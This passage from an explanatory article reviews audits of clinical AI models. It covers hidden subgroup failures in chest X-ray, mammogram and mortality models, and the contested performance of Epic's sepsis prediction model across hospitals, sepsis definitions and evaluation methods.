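| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Pneumothorax | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a chest drain) | 0.77 (without a drain) |

The most worrying result concerns pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist who looked through the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then checked every case in the test set for one and found it in 80% of the pneumothoraces. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue, so it did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those already treated. Even at a threshold low enough to flag half of the patients without a pneumothorax,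 it missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

The paper's abstract reports performance differences of "over 20%" on important subsets. This is a relative difference, since 0.94 is 22% higher than 0.77. The absolute difference is 17 percentage points.

For hip fractures, the overall AUROC was 0.994, and the subgroup AUROCs did not differ significantly from it. The gap appeared only in sensitivity at the chosen threshold, so an audit that compared only AUROCs would have missed it. For limb X-rays, only 60% of the degenerative joint disease was originally labelled abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors may be labelling errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that the performance gap for this disease matters much clinically, since it is rarely urgent.

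The paper describes two ways for people to find such subgroups. Experts can label them in advance, which only works for those they think of, or look for patterns in the errors, which is how the radiologist found the drains. Algorithms can also search for subgroups, though the simple one tested in this study found the drains but failed on the limb X-rays.

### Chest X-rays and underdiagnosis

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) is the best-known audit of recorded patient groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The networks' AUROC, averaged over all labels, was between 0.81 and 0.86.

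They then looked at the label "no finding", which means the model detected no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays doctors read first, these patients would wait longest.

Only the collection from a Boston hospital had data on race and insurance. In it, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford collection. In the third collection, from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest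 rates. That hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the collection's test set had few patients over 80.

The groups with the most underdiagnosis generally had the least overdiagnosis, meaning the model wrongly reported disease in a smaller share of their healthy members. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective bias, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds.

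Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. The audit used one threshold for everybody, but "no finding" was much more common in some groups. In the Stanford data, that label applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40 and 14% to 21% of women under 40, depending on race. With a shared threshold, even a model that estimates risk correctly can miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms among them.

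Their other objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If doctors often miss disease in one group, the archive records the missed cases as healthy, in both the training and test data. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes would agree with the labels and look fair, while a model that spotted the missed disease would be marked wrong. The labels were also noisy, and the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 on a sample that radiologists had checked. A second published letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), raised the problem of confounding.

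Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that a higher miss rate harms a group even if a difference in prevalence explains it. That seems right, since a sick young woman whom the model classifies as healthy waits longer for care whatever the reason for the error. But Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the cause determines the remedy. Developers can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds if the cause is a different mix of patients, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

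The comparison between subgroups also depends on the measure. Among patients whom the model labelled "no finding", a smaller share of women than men were ill, and a smaller share of younger patients than older ones. By this measure, the model performed better for women and younger patients.

Such gaps also appear in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a general-purpose model that learns from images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. This audit also relied on the "no finding" label, so both objections above apply to it.

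### Mammograms with detailed labels

Race and age are easy to audit because hospitals record them, but a model may fail in subgroups defined by other characteristics. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a mammogram archive with unusually detailed labels. They trained a network to tell normal patches from patches a radiologist had marked for follow-up, and tested it on 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients.

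| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 0.975 | 93% |
| White patients | 0.972 | 92% |
| Black patients | 0.976 | 93% |
| Under 50 | 0.970 | 92% |
| Over 70 | 0.975 | 93% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 0.953 | 90% |
| Architectural distortion | 0.914 | 81% |

The model missed 7% of all abnormal patches but 19% of those with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, often without a visible lump. A breakdown by race and age would have shown almost no difference in performance.

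Breast density varies with race and age, so Woo and colleagues used a regression to separate their effects. After adjustment, race and age no longer predicted false alarms, but density did. The odds of a false alarm were 2.4 times as high in heterogeneously dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones, and 3.9 times as high in extremely dense breasts. The adjusted odds of a miss were 2.6 times as high for patches with architectural distortion. The abstract gives a risk ratio of only 1.04, which is hard to reconcile with miss rates of 19% and 7%.

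Confounding probably explains only part of that last change. The unadjusted tests compared 200 random resamples of the test set for each group, and drawing more resamples can make almost any difference statistically significant. The adjusted tests did not have this problem, so some of the differences that were significant before adjustment may have been due to chance.

The high sensitivity is also weak evidence of how well the model detects cancer. A patch counted as abnormal if a radiologist had found it suspicious, and only 175 of the test patches came from confirmed cancers.

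### When the best model on average is worse for many patients

A hospital choosing between models will usually pick the most accurate one and expect it to remain the most accurate on new patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation on 1,800 chest X-ray models. They trained the models on four public collections to detect any abnormality in an X-ray, then tested them on a fifth, the Boston collection.

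Across all 71,433 Boston images, models that were more accurate on the original collections were generally more accurate in Boston too, as expected, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the Boston images in which that correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that had done better on the original collections tended to do worse on this subset. Those models did so much better on the remaining images that the overall correlation was still strongly positive.

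Several checks suggest that this result is not just an artifact of how the images were selected. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was only weak on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subset was not just a set of hard cases. The researchers also chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. Part of the pattern could be described in clinical terms, since models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest) or disease of the pleura (the lining around the lungs).

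MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range covers several datasets, including drawings and online comments, and the 75% comes from the chest X-rays. Her statement is stronger than the correlation supports, because −0.60 across many models is a tendency and does not mean that the best model came last. A hospital also couldn't use the subset to decide which patients need extra care, because the algorithm chose images by how models performed on them and most have no simple clinical description. The abstract of the published version by Salaudeen and colleagues is suitably cautious. It says that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, whereas an earlier version said that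 it "is often" one.

Models with the same AUROC can also disagree about individual patients. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compared five algorithms for predicting deaths among 4,377 covid-19 patients at five Brazilian hospitals in 2020. When trained on data from all the hospitals, each algorithm had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. All five predicted correctly for 66.5% of the test patients and incorrectly for 11.5%. For the other 22%, the choice of algorithm determined whether the prediction was right.

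The researchers also sorted patients into five clusters by their age, vital signs and blood results. An algorithm called TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.75 in a cluster with low white cell counts and fast breathing, compared with about 0.85 in the other four. This does not show how a finished model would perform in that cluster, because the researchers retrained the algorithms within each one. The clusters also appear to contain duplicates. They total 4,384 records, half of them deaths, although only 28% of the patients died. Those figures match a training set in which the researchers had copied the records of patients who died to balance the outcomes. If the clusters came from that set, copies of the same patient could end up in both the training and the test portions, which would inflate the AUROC and could favour algorithms that memorise well.

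When the researchers trained the algorithms separately at each hospital, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73 at the two hospitals with the highest death rates, which supplied 53% of the patients, and between 0.82 and 0.90 at the other three. The AUROC of 0.86 for all patients together is probably due in part to pairs of patients from different hospitals, since death rates ranged from 7% to 61% across hospitals.

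### Audits that found small gaps

In some audits, the overall figure describes every group fairly well. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, trained models to predict which patients would return to a Boston hospital within 30 days of discharge. The fairness audit covered 62,285 later admissions and 16 subgroups.

| Groups compared | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Largest gap in share of readmissions missed |
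|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 0.683 (Asian) | 0.694 (Black) | 3.4 points |
| Age | 0.685 (18–50) | 0.697 (over 85) | 1.6 points |
| Sex | 0.689 (female) | 0.690 (male) | 0.6 points |
| Insurance | 0.678 (Medicaid) | 0.708 (other) | 3.2 points |

The model's AUROC was 0.689 over all patients and close to that in each group. PPV was also similar, between 28% and 30% in every group. The smallest group had more than 1,700 admissions, so this is reasonable evidence against large gaps between these groups at this hospital. But the model's performance was mediocre in every group, and it missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each. The model also had no laboratory results among its inputs, and the audit did not compare groups by illness, the comparison in which the mammogram model had its largest gap.

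*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* is also reassuring, but has less data. It compared AI with human readers on 45,602 women and found no notable differences across groups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density and X-ray equipment. Comparing AI and human readers on the same group is useful because some groups are harder for any reader. However, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For women scanned on Siemens equipment, the AI's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower, but this estimate was based on only 35 cases and its confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so it can't rule out a serious gap.

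Chance can also produce apparent performance gaps when a subgroup is small. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data, and the difference between them and white patients was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between men and women. The model did perform significantly better for white patients than for Black patients. The gap for Black patients looked much larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.61 overall and 0.45 for Black patients, but that measure depends on prevalence, and 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients.

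### A model that seemed better for Black patients

A higher AUROC in a minority group may not mean that a model works better for that group. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*. Their model predicted which patients in Michigan would still be filling opioid prescriptions months after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, even though Black patients were less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the study.

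They suspected the difference came from the patients. Black patients varied more in their pain, other illnesses and predicted risk. A group that includes many people at very high and very low risk is easier to rank, as in the earlier blood test example.

To check, they matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two similar white patients and ran the same model again. The AUROC for white patients rose to 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, while for Black patients it stayed at 0.93. The difference was no longer statistically significant. A second model, for patients who had not recently taken opioids, showed a similar pattern, although its original gap (0.71 against 0.59) had not been significant.

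Matching removed roughly a third to a half of the first model's gap, so Ladhania and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say patient characteristics explain "much of" it. The gap also lost significance partly because matching left fewer white patients. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a higher AUROC as a sign of better care. At the threshold they used, the same model had lower specificity for Black patients, which means more false alarms among those who did not develop the problem. The researchers argue that patients may be better off in a group with uniformly low risk, even if the model's AUROC is lower there.

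They attribute the pattern to "upstream bias", meaning unequal care or measurement that shapes the data before anyone trains a model. They acknowledge that matching can't establish this, because it shows only that the groups differ in ways that affect the AUROC, not why they differ.

### What the archive leaves out

The opioid study's labels are also hard to verify. The study counted filled prescriptions, and earlier research had found that Black patients have less access to opioids. A low-risk prediction would count as correct for a patient who wanted opioids but couldn't get them. In another part of their audit, Roller and colleagues examined a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a manual check found that about 30% of the real-world labels were wrong. An error rate that high could easily hide a gap between groups or create a false one.

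Auditors can only compare groups that someone has recorded. Two of the three chest X-ray collections had no data on race, and the third, from Boston, lacked it for about 100,000 images. Only 15.5% of the Brazilian covid-19 patients had a recorded ethnicity. Patients with missing data can also be a group that needs checking. When the patient's age was missing, the urgency model of Roller and colleagues caught 67% of the most urgent cases, compared with 86% overall.

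No clinician acted on the predictions in these archives either. If a model misses a pneumothorax, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray may catch it, or may trust the model, look less carefully and miss it too. The audit records the same error in both cases, although the patient goes untreated only in the second.

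## One sepsis model measured at many hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until it is well under way. In 2018 Epic Systems, which also makes the deterioration score used at Stanford and Yale, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on.

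Because so many hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, outside researchers could test it on patients as it scored them. They reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.94. Some of that spread comes from differences in the patients and some from a new version of the model, but much of it comes from what the researchers decided to count.

### Version 1 in Michigan and elsewhere

The first version was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

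*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). About one alert in eight was correct. An alert could most obviously have helped patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and only 183 such patients got one.

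Epic replied that the researchers had set the threshold too low. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more than 67% of sepsis cases, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

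In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to differences in how Epic and his team defined sepsis and its onset. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

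The model's performance also depends on which patients a hospital treats. A 2023 research letter covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC for each hospital, later supplied by the letter's research team, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%).

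The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. That is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

### Learning from the doctor's orders

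Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon. She orders a blood culture to test for bacteria, a lactate measurement to look for signs that tissues are short of oxygen, and an antibiotic. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises. At 12:50 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 12:50 will credit the model with an early warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection before the score rose.

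*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. It scored version 1 in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
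| Only those before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 does not measure early warning, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more interesting, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or a lactate measurement before the patient met the criteria. The median order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate came 43 to 55 minutes before the criteria were met. Counting only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, while the same cut-off for fluids left it at 0.61.

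Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, and conclude that the model had been relying partly on clinicians' judgement. But leakage doesn't account for the whole fall, because moving the cut-off earlier also leaves the model with less information (a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record instead of 79). To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell 9 points, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 15 points for Epic's model, so perhaps 6 of the 15 points come from Epic's use of clinicians' actions. This split is rough, because the two models differ in other ways.

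Whatever the reason for the fall, version 1 was still a poor early warning, because it flagged only one in five patients with sepsis before a clinician had started to act.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted measurements, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records, which Epic calls localisation. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

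*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The visits date from the day each system switched the model on and include emergency patients who went home. All four systems had first tuned the model to their own patients. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

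| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
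| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

These results are much better than version 1's in Michigan in 2021, but comparing the two studies exaggerates the improvement. The four systems also ran version 1 silently on the same visits, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The same model did better than its 0.63 in Michigan because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different. Version 2 still performed better at every site and threshold, with a PPV of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

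The most practical finding is that an alert threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more alerts than it needed if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. The AUROC is also a poor guide to how often an alert is right. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and Oregon the second lowest, yet an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common.

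The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice because version 2's scores are unreliable in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%. No model could have given much warning of these cases, but the 60% figure still overstates how much of a hospital's sepsis version 2 would catch.

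The researchers also audited the model's fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that its performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major exceptions. This is reassuring, but sepsis may still go unrecorded more often in some groups.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, ran version 2 silently from March to August 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis across the same 198,494 visits. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the definition researchers mostly use. Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge hospital quality, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public health surveillance.

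| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| What starts the clock | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Median hours from arrival to onset | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

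Every column uses the same model, patients and scores. The model has its highest AUROC under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its highest area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with prevalence, under Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues judge in their summary that the model performs slightly better under Sepsis-3, since alerts were also more likely to be correct under that definition.

The later a definition places the onset of sepsis, the higher the model's AUROC. Timing probably explains some of the difference, because a later onset allows more measurements from a patient who is getting visibly worse. The definitions also include different patients, so timing is unlikely to explain all of it.

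The choice of sepsis definition also affects any test of whether the model relies on clinicians' orders. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3, but there were hardly any such scores to exclude because the culture or antibiotic sets the time of onset under that definition. For a similar reason, the small drop at the four health systems (for instance, from 0.92 to 0.90 at MetroHealth) is less convincing evidence that the model doesn't rely on orders, since their version of Sepsis-3 also required a culture and antibiotics.

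SEP-1 provides a fairer test because it dates the onset of sepsis from signs of illness. Under SEP-1, the AUROC fell only slightly, which is decent evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' orders than version 1 did. Version 1 also held up worse than version 2 in the four-system study, which used the same definition of sepsis for both.

At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They write in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That is true when the cutoff is cultures or antibiotics, but it is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same restriction. Both changes might have occurred because the remaining patients were sicker,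 and sepsis was more common and harder to pick out among them. If so, the fall in AUROC is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems.

### Why 0.89 becomes 0.75

The same hospitals had another AUROC of 0.75, which is easier to explain. It comes from breaking down the Sepsis-3 result by type of visit.

| Type of visit | Visits | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
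| Emergency department, then admitted | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| All visits | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

(The total includes 1,397 admissions from obstetrics, with one case of sepsis among them.)

Patients admitted from the emergency department make up 74% of the sepsis cases, but the model ranks them much less well than the pooled AUROC suggests. The gap arises because the pooled AUROC is calculated from pairs of one case and one non-case, and 70% of the non-cases are patients who were never admitted. As a result, 52% of the pairs compare a sepsis patient ill enough to be admitted from the emergency department with a patient who was seen there but not admitted. Only 15% compare two patients who were both admitted from the emergency department.

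A rough calculation from the table suggests that pairs of patients from different types of visit must have an average AUROC of about 0.92 for the overall AUROC to reach 0.89. So much of the model's high score comes from separating people with serious illness from people with problems like a sprained ankle, which the emergency doctors also did when they decided whom to admit.

The 0.75 is low partly because admitted patients resemble each other, like the older patients in the blood test example. Dutta and colleagues call this a compression of risk and found it in each group of sicker patients they examined. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC for the whole visit was 0.74 among patients whom triage nurses had put in the most urgent category and 0.95 among those in the least urgent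 of the four categories reported.

The gap was even wider under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The overall AUROC was 0.85, but it was 0.69 for patients admitted from the emergency department, 0.67 for direct admissions and 0.60 after operations. A ward doctor who saw only the overall figure would expect the model to perform much better on the ward's patients than it does. Differences by race were smaller. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients, who had a lower rate of sepsis.

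This probably explains some of the variation between the four health systems as well. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was 0.90 or more, and about a day at Michigan and Oregon. Many of the short visits must have been emergency patients who went home, and a model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the complexity of patients at the two specialist centres and to sepsis that begins in the hospital, which is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Their results don't rule out either explanation, and a breakdown by type of visit at each system would help to settle the question.

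Breaking the results down by patient group also changes where a hospital would set its alert threshold. Across all visits at Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. It detected 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of visits, and 11% of the flags were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance was at 18. That threshold detected 69% of sepsis cases but flagged 36% of these patients, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

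### One result per stay or one per score

All the main figures so far count each hospital stay once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and researchers keep only the highest one before sepsis begins or the patient leaves. If that score crossed the threshold, the patient counts as flagged. Researchers can instead judge every score separately, by checking whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as four hours.

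Suppose a patient crosses the threshold on Monday morning and develops sepsis on Tuesday night. The alert counts as correct when performance is measured per stay, but as a false alarm when it is measured per score with a four-hour limit. Under that limit, every other high score until late on Tuesday is also a false alarm. Both measures are valid, but the per-stay result is more useful to a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, while the per-score result better reflects the experience of a nurse who has to go to the bedside each time an alert arrives.

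At the four health systems, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when calculated per hospital stay and 0.75 to 0.86 when calculated per score, counting only sepsis within the next four hours. PPV fell far more, from 13–26% per stay to 2–4% per score. In Michigan, clinicians would have had to evaluate 69 high scores to find one case of sepsis within four hours. Many of those would be repeat scores for the same few patients, so the workload would be somewhat lighter than the number suggests. Hospitals usually silence an alert for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, which cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

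*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. The study tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated by stay, with 6 false alerts for each true one, but 0.62 when calculated by score, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance.

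They argue that scoring by stay makes a model look better than it is, because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any false alarm from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. But the median stay without sepsis lasted only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

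This objection is sound for data with many short emergency visits, but the bias can also make a model look worse. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, all the patients were inpatients. Those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The patients without sepsis therefore had more time to reach a high score, which lowers the AUROC and may help explain why version 1 scored 0.47, slightly below chance. Anyone comparing AUROCs by stay needs to know how long the patients without the outcome were in the hospital.

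Tuttle and colleagues got the 0.62 by computing an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaging them, so they compared only patients at the same point in their stay. The Mass General Brigham analysis, which found an AUROC by score of 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, seems to have pooled scores from all hours. Near Boston, 72% of the sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and the model also gave far more high scores in the first two hours than later. Pooling the hours would raise the AUROC because of that pattern, much as pooling types of visit does. Local training may also account for some of the difference between 0.62 and 0.84.

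Muting an alert doesn't always mean missing a patient, because the alert that started the muting may already have brought a nurse to the bedside. But Tuttle and colleagues suggest one danger is that an early false alarm can mute the later, correct one. They also accept that scoring by prediction has problems, since the result depends on the time limit the researcher picks.

At the same threshold of 25, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. Specificity was lower in the older group, at 68% compared with 99% in the younger. The overall sensitivity of 62% is close to the older group's because that group had 550 of the 1,049 cases, while the younger group had 54.

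### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, published between 2018 and August 2025, and set the results beside Epic's own figures.

| Epic tool | Pooled AUROC | Range across sites | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
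| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration score was close to the pooled one. Its figures for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care were higher than the pooled ones, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some of these gaps come from the choice of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer. In the third, which covered a general population aged 65 or older, the AUROC was 0.82.

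The pooled 0.65 for sepsis is based on less evidence than its total of 922,754 hospital stays implies. Nine of the 11 sites come from the 2023 research letter. The other two are the Michigan studies of 2021 and 2024, which took patients from the same hospital in overlapping periods, so the meta-analysis probably counts many stays twice. A pooled mean is also of little use to a hospital choosing a model, because at least 93% of the variation between sites, for every tool, reflected real differences rather than chance. Patel and colleagues advise readers to look at the full range.

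In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has localisation built in, and that its validation at four health systems appeared in 2026. The company also said it already advises customers to validate models locally.

For sepsis, the first point is correct, since all three studies tested version 1. But more than 100 organisations were still running that version in August 2025, so the 0.65 was still relevant to their patients. The four-system study is a weaker defence than Epic implies, because it found wide variation between sites that had all localised the model. It also can't show what localisation adds, since none of the four ran version 2 without it. The untuned model near Boston had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured by hospital stay, within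 the range of the tuned ones. Measuring the benefit of localisation would require running the model with and without it on the same patients.

### Testing a model while its alerts are live

Clinicians at the four health systems were receiving version 2's alerts during the test. This made the conditions realistic, but it also let the model influence the outcomes researchers used to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys, the patient may then count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Without the alert, the same patient might never have been counted. Early treatment can also prevent the organ damage, which makes a good alert look like a false alarm.

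Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They point out that the rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 arrived, and that clinicians at all four systems had already used version 1's alerts, so they were not responding to alerts for the first time. Both points reduce the concern, but the overall rate could stay steady even if different patients were being tested. The comparison between versions is also slightly unfair, since version 2 was prompting doctors to order tests while version 1 ran silently.

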